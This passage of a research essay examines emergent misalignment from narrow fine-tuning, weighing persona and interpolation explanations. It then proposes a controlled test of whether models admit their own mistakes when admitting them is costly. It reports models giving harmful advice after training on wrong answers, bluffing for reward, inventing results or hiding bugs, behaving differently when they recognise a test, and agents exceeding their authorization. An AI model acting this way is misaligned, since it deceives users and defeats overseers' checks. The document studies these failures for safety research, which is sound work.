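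The researchers fine-tuned this model and the ordinary GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and also on insecure code. For each domain, they trained controls on correct answers. Training on wrong answers made both models broadly misaligned to a similar degree, while the controls did not become broadly misaligned. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Before this fine-tuning, the model without safety training already scored 7% on the same misalignment test, but its bad answers fell into a few narrow areas.

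The loss of safety training therefore can't be the whole explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein found, however, that models with better initial behavior worsened more, which they interpret as erosion of existing alignment. They acknowledge that those models might instead be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. A model that starts with a high score can also lose more points.

### A character learned in pretraining

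Wang and colleagues prefer an explanation that begins with pretraining. To predict text by many kinds of people, a model learns to represent many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Writing insecure code without a warning is more typical of a malicious character than of a careful one, so strengthening the malicious character reduces the error on the training examples. The model also learned in pretraining how such characters talk about power, money and other people, so strengthening the character makes the model talk that way about those subjects too.

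In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) generalize this explanation to AI assistants. They propose that post-training selects and refines one of the characters the model learned to simulate. This would also explain why beneficial training in one domain can improve behavior in others.

Probability theory gives an idealized version of the selection step:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) · P(examples | character)

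Suppose the odds against a malicious character start at 1,000 to 1, and that such a character is twice as likely as a careful one to write each insecure answer. Ten independent examples multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the two characters about equally likely. After 20 examples, the malicious character is about 1,000 times as likely. If the user has asked for insecure code for a class, both characters would supply it, so the odds don't change. This is why the control with a legitimate purpose matters so much to the persona explanation. A real network doesn't do this calculation, and its weights change gradually, but the example shows how a little narrow evidence could change behavior everywhere.

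A model that learns a rule gets it from the training examples themselves. When a model adopts a persona instead, the examples only identify a character, and the model draws on pretraining for how that character behaves in the held-out class, which was absent from fine-tuning. The two explanations can overlap, since a character might follow rules, but they predict different results in some tests.

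| Test | Rule | Interpolation | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits that the examples don't imply, such as a name | no change | no change | change together |
| Questions less and less like the training data | constant wherever the rule applies | misbehavior fades | roughly constant |
| Training with the character's internal representation blocked | fault can still spread | fault can still reach similar cases | fault doesn't spread |

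### Evidence for a persona

The bird names and the biographical answers are the best behavioral evidence for a persona, because training on them changed traits that no sensible rule about the examples would cover. The evidence from insecure code is less decisive, because a broad rule such as "harm people when you can" would also produce bad advice about money, though it wouldn't obviously produce praise for Nazis.

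Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to analyze GPT-4o's internal activity and found a "toxic persona" feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. Reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers during training sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

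Other work links such features to pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text associated with the features that cause misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The search shows only what the features respond to. Retraining the model without those stories would test whether it develops the features anyway.

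In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tried blocking a persona during training. He had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model process identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful. From the difference in the model's internal activity, he extracted a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated domains. When he removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. When he added the persona directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

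This result seems to fit the persona explanation, but the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow fault it was being taught. The experiment therefore can't show whether the persona is needed for the fault to spread or just for the model to learn it at all. Nadaf also extracted the directions from a model that had already gone through post-training, so he could not establish where they came from. In his runs, insecure code for a legitimate purpose produced 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for ordinary insecure code. The persona explanation relies heavily on the legitimate-purpose control producing fewer misaligned answers, but on this smaller model it produced more.

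Quick recovery could be further evidence that a model had merely switched characters, since such a model should be easy to switch back, but it can also have other causes. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with 35 small training steps on correct health advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, reports that almost immediate recovery in its own experiments was largely an artifact of the length of the training answers.

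### Evidence for interpolation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models misbehaved more on questions that resembled their training data. This relationship should be weak if training simply switched the model to an evil character. They took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how far the original model's internal representation of each was from the average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, more distant prompts got less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

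Format mattered as well as topic. When the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. There was also no single direction for misalignment. Removing a model's own misalignment direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. This is hard to reconcile with one general evil persona, though there could be several different ones.

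For comparison, Li, Dai and colleagues told models directly to be evil. The correlation with distance then averaged −0.08 across four models, and they conclude that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. But the correlation was −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another, so a model with an explicitly evil persona can also behave worse near the training data.

The tests by Dubiński and colleagues are more convincing because they changed features that should be irrelevant. Asking for a Python string, for example, doesn't make a harmful answer more appropriate. The researchers also tried to prevent the Hitler persona by adding an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This mostly worked when they tested the model without the instruction. But the persona often came back when they told the model never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction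 that shares most of its words with the training one but means the opposite.

Even so, the models' behavior after such a cue went beyond the training task. A model trained on insecure code gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views, just as a model that needed no cue did. Dubiński and colleagues call these "conditional personas". Most plausibly, resemblance to the training data often determines when the misbehavior appears, while a character from pretraining determines much of what the model then does.

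In the runs where insecure code led to misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment became detectable. Models therefore may not initially learn the task through a persona. However, Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature strengthen when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though their behavioral test still detected no misalignment. The internal change may therefore come before misalignment is detectable in behavior.

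### Predicting how far a fault spreads

A low rate of misbehavior in a held-out domain could mean that the fault didn't generalize, or just that the model hadn't learned it well. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide a way to tell these apart. They trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one domain and tested them in others, using many different training settings. The two rates approximately followed

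Φ⁻¹(p_new) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

where p_trained and p_new are the rates of the fault in the trained and held-out domains, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, for example, a model with the fault in 50% of answers in the trained domain would show it in 31% of answers in the new one. At 84% in the trained domain, the rate in the new one would be 50%.

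For each pair of domains, roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes and families. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so a setting that seemed to stop the fault from spreading had usually only weakened it everywhere. Lines fitted without a given model predicted that model's results well for flattery (a median R² of 0.94) but less reliably for unsafe advice (0.67).

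Flattery was about as common in new domains as in the trained one, which is what we would expect if the models had learned either a rule or a persona. Unsafe advice usually spread less completely, and even with the same training examples, how far it spread depended on which layers of the network the researchers trained. When they trained only the last three layers, models could learn to give unsafe medical advice about as often as some fully trained models while giving much less unsafe advice about home repairs.

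## Designing a held-out test for a safety disposition

Each of the experiments on safety training used some of the controls that a held-out test needs. The illustrative design below combines them to test whether a model is disposed to tell the user about its own mistakes. The scenarios are fictional, as are any numbers given without a source.

The design tests whether a model that learned to admit mistakes when admitting them carried no penalty will also admit them when it would be penalized, for example with a lower score or the end of its task. This penalty is separate from the harm the mistake does to other people. A model might lose a customer's money and face no penalty for admitting it, or misspell one name in a report and fail the whole task for admitting it.

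There is good evidence that training can make a model bluff when honesty earns less reward on average. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models to judge whether a Python function was correct. The answer "correct" always earned a reward of b. The answer "buggy" earned r, but only if the model also gave an input on which the function failed. If the model finds such an input with probability p, then on a buggy function an honest answer earns pr on average, while bluffing by answering "correct" earns b. No run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing, but most runs with pr/b well below 1 did. With p = 0.75 and b = 1, r would have to be more than about 1.33 for honesty to earn more than bluffing.

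### Crossing mistakes with costs

The design has two features with two values each, as in the partial-exposure test with colors and shapes.

| | Admitting a mistake would be free | Admitting a mistake would be costly |
|---|---|---|
| **No mistake** | report success | report success |
| **Mistake** | tell the user | held out (correct response: tell the user) |

A model that interpolates has no clear answer for a costly mistake, because the case resembles both the free mistakes, where the model told the user, and the costly cases without a mistake, where it reported success.

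At least two rules fit the training data.

| Situation | "Admit mistakes" | "Admit mistakes when it is free" |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, free | report success | report success |
| No mistake, costly | report success | report success |
| Mistake, free | tell the user | tell the user |
| Mistake, costly (held out) | tell the user | keep quiet |

The candidate rules agree on every training case and disagree on the held-out class, so the test measures which rule this training tends to produce. Developers need to know this because ordinary safety data can easily fit all of these rules too.

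To make the broader rule more natural, an experimenter can add indirect evidence for it to the training data, such as examples where the model reports a colleague's error or a disappointing result even though doing so means failing the task. These examples stay outside the held-out class because the model hasn't made a mistake, but they suggest that it should report problems even when that means failing. They belong in a separate arm of the experiment because adding them changes what is being tested.

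### Building the scenarios

Suppose the model works as a bookkeeping agent. It enters 200 invoices, and while checking the totals it sees that it used last month's exchange rate for 12 of them. It then writes a report for the user. The test has two versions, which differ only in what the user has said about errors. In the version without a penalty, the user has said that corrections are routine. In the version with a penalty, the user has said that any run with errors counts as failed and that another system will then take over the account.

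Other tasks can come from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), a benchmark built on everyday obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. An agent that can't download a file may invent one and claim that the download succeeded. This design needs the model to make a mistake of its own, so the scenario would continue past the tool failure, for example by having the model accidentally analyze a similar file and then notice.

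A model's silence about a mistake is informative only if the model knows about the mistake. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) used separate questions to check what three small models knew, and found that they retracted at most about a quarter of the answers they knew to be wrong. The experimenter can do the same check by asking a fresh copy of the model whether the exchange rate is right, and dropping the cases where it can't tell.

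The closest real experiment suggests that the mistakes should also be the model's own. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answered a factual question, correctly or not, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave the fine-tuned and original models long tasks with instructions to pursue a secret goal and not reveal it. When questioned afterward, the fine-tuned model admitted to having a secret goal almost every time, while the original never did.

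This transfer largely disappeared when the researchers supplied the wrong answers and trained the model only on the admissions, and also when the admissions matched the truth but not what the model believed. *Spilling the Beans* trained the model both to give false answers and to admit them. A safety team would prefer to avoid training a model to give false answers, and could instead use tasks on which the starting model already makes many mistakes, though these may not work as well.

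The design described here could still add to this experiment's findings. The model confessed only when asked, and the only downside of confessing was disobeying an instruction. Training also reduced the model's general compliance with such instructions from 72% to 61%. That drop is too small to explain why the model confessed almost every time, but it may have contributed. The main results also come from a single training run, with 20 transcripts per condition.

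OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training that closely matches the case where a model can admit mistakes without lowering its reward. After each answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a separate confession. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the answer. The held-out class would be mistakes that the model has to volunteer in the answer itself, where admitting them could lower its reward.

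The design measures a silence rate, the share of known mistakes that the model's report doesn't clearly disclose. OpenAI's headline result is instead a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. On tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. If it had misbehaved in a quarter of them, it would have failed to confess 17.6% of its misbehavior.

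The test should count a vague disclosure as silence. A disclosure passes only if the user could find and correct the mistake after reading it. Digital Applied (2026), describing Anthropic's tests of honesty about failed coding work, reports that Claude Mythos 5 was more likely to present a real bug as a "design decision" than to flag it.

### The arms

Suppose the full training set has 4,000 cases, 1,000 in each cell. All the arms start from the same model and train for the same number of steps.

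| Arm | Training | Alternative explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | 1,000 cases from each cell | The model can't learn to admit costly mistakes at all |
| Class held out | All cases except the costly mistakes | (this is the arm under test) |
| Random removal | 1,000 mistakes removed by chance | The held-out arm had too few examples |
| Generic reward | The held-out arm's prompts, with a reward for general helpfulness | The prompts or the extra training caused the improvement |
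| No disposition training | Ordinary data in place of these cases | An earlier stage had already taught the model to admit costly mistakes |

The random removal should take its 1,000 cases from the 2,000 mistakes. That leaves about 500 mistakes with no downside to admitting them and 500 with one, so this arm and the held-out arm both train on 1,000 admissions. If the experimenter removed cases from all four cells instead, the random arm would keep about 1,500 admissions and might do better for that reason alone.

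The generic-reward arm uses exactly the held-out arm's prompts, a match that OpenAI's version of this control lacked.

In the arm without disposition training, the model should keep quiet more often in the costly scenarios than in the free ones, perhaps 40% of the time compared with 15%. If the two rates are equal, the stated cost gives the model no reason to keep quiet, and the held-out class is not really a different kind of situation. Li, Phuong and Tan acknowledge that their instruction to keep a secret may have been a weak incentive.

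A sixth arm could remove every high-pressure case from training, including those without a mistake. If its model admits mistakes on high-pressure tasks more often than the held-out arm's model does, the difference is an exemplar bias. The held-out arm's model would have learned to report success on high-pressure tasks because every high-pressure example it saw reported success.

Besides running the usual leak checks, the experimenter should remove from every arm any tasks that reward an unverified claim of success. A company's ordinary reinforcement learning may include such tasks. They reward the model for staying silent about a serious mistake, so they would teach it the opposite of the disposition.

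### Test sets at increasing distance

All the arms take the same tests, which differ from the training cases by one more feature at each step.

| Test set | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | only the details | other invoices, free to admit |
| Near | the combination | the same kind of invoice, costly to admit |
| New task | also the work | the model deletes the wrong test records while repairing software |
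| New cost | also the loss | admitting the mistake would end a project that the model was told to protect |
| New format | also the setting | the mistake comes early in a week-long project, and nobody asks for a report |

A model that has learned the rule "admit mistakes" should do about equally well on every set, as long as it knows about the mistake. A model that interpolates should stay silent about its mistakes more often as the sets get further from its training data. But the later sets may also be harder, so the fair comparison on each set is with the full-coverage arm, which was trained with no situations removed.

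Every set also needs cases without a mistake, because a model that always apologizes would have a silence rate of zero. Training can produce such a model. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised the relative reward for the honest verdict to pr/b = 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

### How many scenarios and how many runs

Before training, the experimenter decides the smallest difference the test should detect. Suppose models in the random-removal arm fail to report about 5% of serious mistakes, and models in the held-out arm about 10%. These rates are realistic for current models. According to Digital Applied, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of failed coding work 4.6% of the time and Mythos 5 6.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

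The standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, is

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where n is the number of independent scenarios per arm and p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For 5% and 10%,

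n = (0.730 + 0.311)² / 0.0025 ≈ 434.

Medical researchers use the same calculation. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* applies it to these rates for repeat surgery on broken ankles and gets 433 patients per group.

A non-significant difference between two arms doesn't show that they are equal. If the models in both arms stay silent in 5% of 434 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +3 points. The experimenter could conclude that holding out the class raised the rate of silence by no more than about 3 points, but not that it had no effect.

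A model that never keeps quiet during the test may still have a true silence rate above zero. With a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero failures in n trials put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for drug trials and adds that researchers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the harm. If the grader in this design catches only half of the silent reports, zero detected failures in 300 trials only limit the true rate to about 2%.

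### Why related scenarios count for less

These numbers assume independent scenarios, and ten versions of the invoice story with different names and amounts are not independent. If each template has m versions and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, then N scenarios are worth only

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten versions per template and ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 434 scenarios are worth about 117. To get the full 434, the experimenter would need about 1,600 scenarios from 160 templates.

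Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found an even larger effect in practice. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once he accounted for the grouping, so the test would need about nine times as many questions to reach the precision it seemed to have. Running each scenario several times helps, but it can't replace new scenarios. In one of Miller's examples, repetition could remove at most two thirds of the variance.

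Miller also recommends comparing two models scenario by scenario, because a scenario that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If the results of two arms have a correlation of 0.3, comparing them this way reduces the number of scenarios needed from about 430 to about 310.

This comparison works only if all the arms have the same mistakes to report. If each arm did the bookkeeping itself, the arms would make mistakes in different places, and training might also have changed how often they make or notice them. One solution is to have the starting model do all the bookkeeping, then have each arm write a report on the same transcripts. When Li, Phuong and Tan questioned their trained model about the original model's transcripts, it revealed somewhat less than it did about its own, so this method may overstate how often the arms fail to report mistakes. A smaller test in which each arm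 does its own work would show by how much.

Testing more scenarios also doesn't account for variation between training runs. In three of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs at one setting, which differed only in random seed, the final model was honest between 20% and 47% of the time. Suppose the true silence rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run per arm, the difference between two arms then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points from this variation alone, nearly as large as the 5-point difference the experimenter hopes to detect. With eight runs per arm, it falls to 1.5 points.

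Five arms can be paired in ten ways, which makes 40 comparisons across the four test sets with serious mistakes. Even if none of the differences were real, 40 independent comparisons would have an 87% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. The experimenter should therefore name the main comparison in advance, here the held-out arm against random removal on the near set, and correct the others for their number. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this correction, power calculations and grouped scenarios. Chandrahas reanalyzed a ranking of nine models on 14,042 questions and found that three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not significant after correction.

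### From results to conclusions

In the table below, a "low" silence rate on the near set is close to the rate that full coverage should produce, and a "high" rate is close to an untrained model's.

| Full coverage | Random removal | Class held out | Generic reward | No disposition training | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | high | high | Training on free mistakes carried over to costly ones |
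| low | low | high | high | high | The training did not carry over |
| low | high | high | high | high | There were too few examples to tell |
| high | high | high | high | high | The training failed, or the scenarios are too hard |
| low | low | low | low | high | The prompts or the extra training were enough without a reward for admissions |
| low | low | low | low | low | Earlier training had already taught the behavior |

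Real results will often lie between these patterns. If the silence rate is 40% without disposition training, 5% with full coverage and 10% with the class held out, the held-out arm achieved 30 of the 35 percentage points of improvement, or 86%.

The first two patterns each have several possible causes, which the other measurements can help separate.

| Result on the near set | Further result | Most likely explanation |
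|---|---|---|
| Carried over | silence stays low on all the distant sets | the rule "admit mistakes" |
| Carried over | silence rises with distance, but not with full coverage | interpolation |
| Carried over | the model also confesses to mistakes it didn't make | a habit of confessing |
| Carried over | traits that the examples don't imply change too | a persona from pretraining |
| Did not carry over | the model admits nearly all free mistakes and almost no costly ones | the rule "admit mistakes when it is free" |
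| Did not carry over | silence varies with topic and wording | interpolation |
| Mixed | some runs admit nearly everything, others almost nothing | data that fit both rules, with chance deciding between them |

### Models that recognize the test

"Admit mistakes when someone may be checking" is another rule that fits all the training data. A model that recognizes the test would behave the same under this rule as under "admit mistakes", so the design so far can't distinguish the two.

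Current models are fairly good at recognizing tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model scored highest in its family.

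A model may also recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested or graded, which it did not always put into words.

Models' awareness of being tested has already weakened real safety tests. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. Apollo concluded that, given how often the model showed awareness of being tested, low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as quoted by Transformer, a news site about AI.

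Comparing arms only partly solves the problem of models recognizing tests. All the arms see the same scenarios, so if they recognize them equally often, recognition alone can't explain why one arm admits more mistakes than another. But disposition training could teach a model to be honest only when it suspects a test. The experimenter therefore needs to make recognition a third feature of the design by writing two versions of each scenario, one full of signs of a test and one based on records of real work. If a model fails to admit 2% of serious mistakes in the first version and 12% in the second, it has learned a narrower rule than "admit mistakes".

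The test's designers also need to check that the realistic versions look realistic to each arm. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that questions that reveal one model's awareness can work poorly on another, so they used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each model. They also recommend taking the real transcripts from the same model family as the tested model. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and Claude's transcripts looked the most like real use to every judge.

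The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, offers another reply. If the tasks themselves make a model suspicious, it will also be suspicious when it gets the same tasks in real use, so the test still represents real use. This argument works better for bookkeeping errors, which are part of ordinary work, than for a chance to blackmail an executive. That is a good reason to begin with an everyday disposition.

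None of these replies fully solves the problem. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that behavioral tests alone cannot separate an aligned model from one that behaves well only when it detects a test. It adds that the second kind of model might do this for a purpose or merely because it has overfitted to features of tests, and that the test cannot distinguish these two causes. This design therefore supports conclusions only about situations that look to the model like the realistic versions. Broader conclusions would require evidence from inside the model. For example, researchers could suppress its internal representation of being tested and check whether it still admits its mistakes.

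### Repeated tuning that turns the class into a target

Suppose the held-out arm does not report 10% of costly mistakes, and the team tries to improve its training. After each change, the team checks the held-out score, and it keeps the version that scores best. The training data still contains no costly mistakes, but information about them reaches the model through the team's choices.

When a team chooses the version with the best test score, some of the apparent improvement is luck. If 20 versions all have a true silence rate of 10% and the team tests each on 300 independent scenarios, the lowest measured rate will be about 6.8% on average. Retesting the chosen version on new scenarios from the same class would correct this error, but the team still would not know whether a real improvement extends beyond that class. For example, test-like training nearly eliminated blackmail by Claude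 Sonnet 4.5 but not its misbehavior elsewhere.

The remedy is to keep two held-out classes, one for use during development and one for a single test at the end. For example, the development class might contain situations where acting safely leads to a lower score, and the final class might contain situations where it leads to the model being replaced. The team should also record how many times it tests on the development class. It can also check the final method on a larger model, since that model's particular weaknesses couldn't have guided the tuning. Anthropic's work on automated researchers did this with models up to 4.7 times larger. If the team changes the training because of the final test's result, that class becomes part of development and the next final test needs a new one.

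Leaving costly mistakes out of the held-out arm need not make the released model less safe, because that arm is only for measurement and the developer can train the released model on costly mistakes as well. The released model's score on them will then show how well it learned a situation that somebody foresaw, while the held-out arm estimates how well the same kind of training works in situations that nobody covered.

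### Situations nobody thought to hold out

That estimate comes from one class, which the team chose. The team can repeat the design with other classes, such as mistakes that another system would be blamed for or mistakes that the user has already praised. Even if training carries over to all eight held-out classes, it could still fail on up to 31% of all classes. That figure also depends on the eight being a random sample, but they are the ones that somebody found easy to imagine.

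Researchers keep finding new kinds of failure, which can serve as held-out classes that nobody had to plan. In a 2026 follow-up to its research on blackmail, Anthropic described four more from simulated work, including AI agents that secretly changed code and agents that mislabeled transcripts to influence later outcomes. Researchers can test for a new failure in models that finished training before anyone described it, after checking their training data for accidental examples.

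Companies can do the same with real incidents. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond what its instructions authorize. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

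The result is weaker evidence of generalization if the incident influenced Astra's training, because it would then mainly show that OpenAI fixed a known problem. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note clarifying which evaluations it had built after training. It also added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Companies should routinely publish when they built each evaluation, because outsiders otherwise can't tell a held-out class from a training target.

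### Greenblatt's proposal to retrain without recent AI text

All five arms start from a model that has already read a great deal about AI, probably including many transcripts in which other models apologize for mistakes. In 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed that AI companies run an experiment that would remove most of this. A company would repeat its actual training process, ideally near the scale of its leading models, with several changes:

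- It would filter out all transcripts of AI systems and all discussion of how AIs since 2020 behave.
- It would drop all alignment training except a simplified version of its core method.
- It would start the model's written reasoning from clean, simple examples and never train on that reasoning directly.

The company would otherwise train the model on all its usual material for building skills, then study the model, presumably without releasing it.

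The filtering would prevent leaks from earlier training stages and from text by other models, two of the hardest to control. Dropping the extra alignment training addresses repeated tuning across a whole company, in which developers find a fault, adjust the training, test again and carry the changes into the next model. After several generations, it is hard to know whether a model behaves well because the core method generalizes or because the company has corrected one fault after another. If Greenblatt's model admitted mistakes when doing so had a downside, after training only on cases where it had none, those corrections could not be the reason.

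Tice and colleagues ran a similar experiment at a smaller scale by training models on filtered text. Their filter targeted text about AI regardless of when it was written, whereas Greenblatt's would leave in older science fiction, from which a model could still learn how a rogue computer behaves. Both approaches also leave in people's accounts of their own mistakes, so a success could still come from a human character the model learned in pretraining.

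A failure would be ambiguous too. A model learns much of what it knows about which AI actions people object to, such as exploiting a flaw in a test, from the text that the filter would remove. It might exploit the flaw because it never learned that people consider this wrong, not because the core method generalizes badly. It would be better to test whether such a model hides its mistakes, because human writing makes clear why people object to that.

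The main obstacle is cost. Greenblatt gives no estimate, but Tice and colleagues' models allow a rough one. Each needed about 2.3 × 10²² operations, at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, and took about 20,000 GPU hours to train. At the same efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ operations, a cautious assumption for a leading model, would take about 88 million GPU hours. That would cost about $175 million at an assumed $2 per hour, and the company could not sell the resulting model.

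The price doesn't include the staff needed to filter the data and rebuild post-training without text written by other models. Greenblatt suggests that if the training needs help from a slightly weaker AI, the company could first train one in the same simplified way. He acknowledges that experiments like this may be very hard to do well. A company could hardly afford to repeat the full run with several seeds, so nobody would know how much of the result was due to chance in pretraining.

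He thinks fairly small versions could still be interesting. The five arms differ only in post-training, so they can all start from one model pretrained on filtered text. The experimenter then pays for pretraining only once and can spend the rest of the budget on eight short post-training runs for each arm. The model would have to be larger than those of Tice and colleagues, which were too weak to work as agents and so could not have done the bookkeeping.
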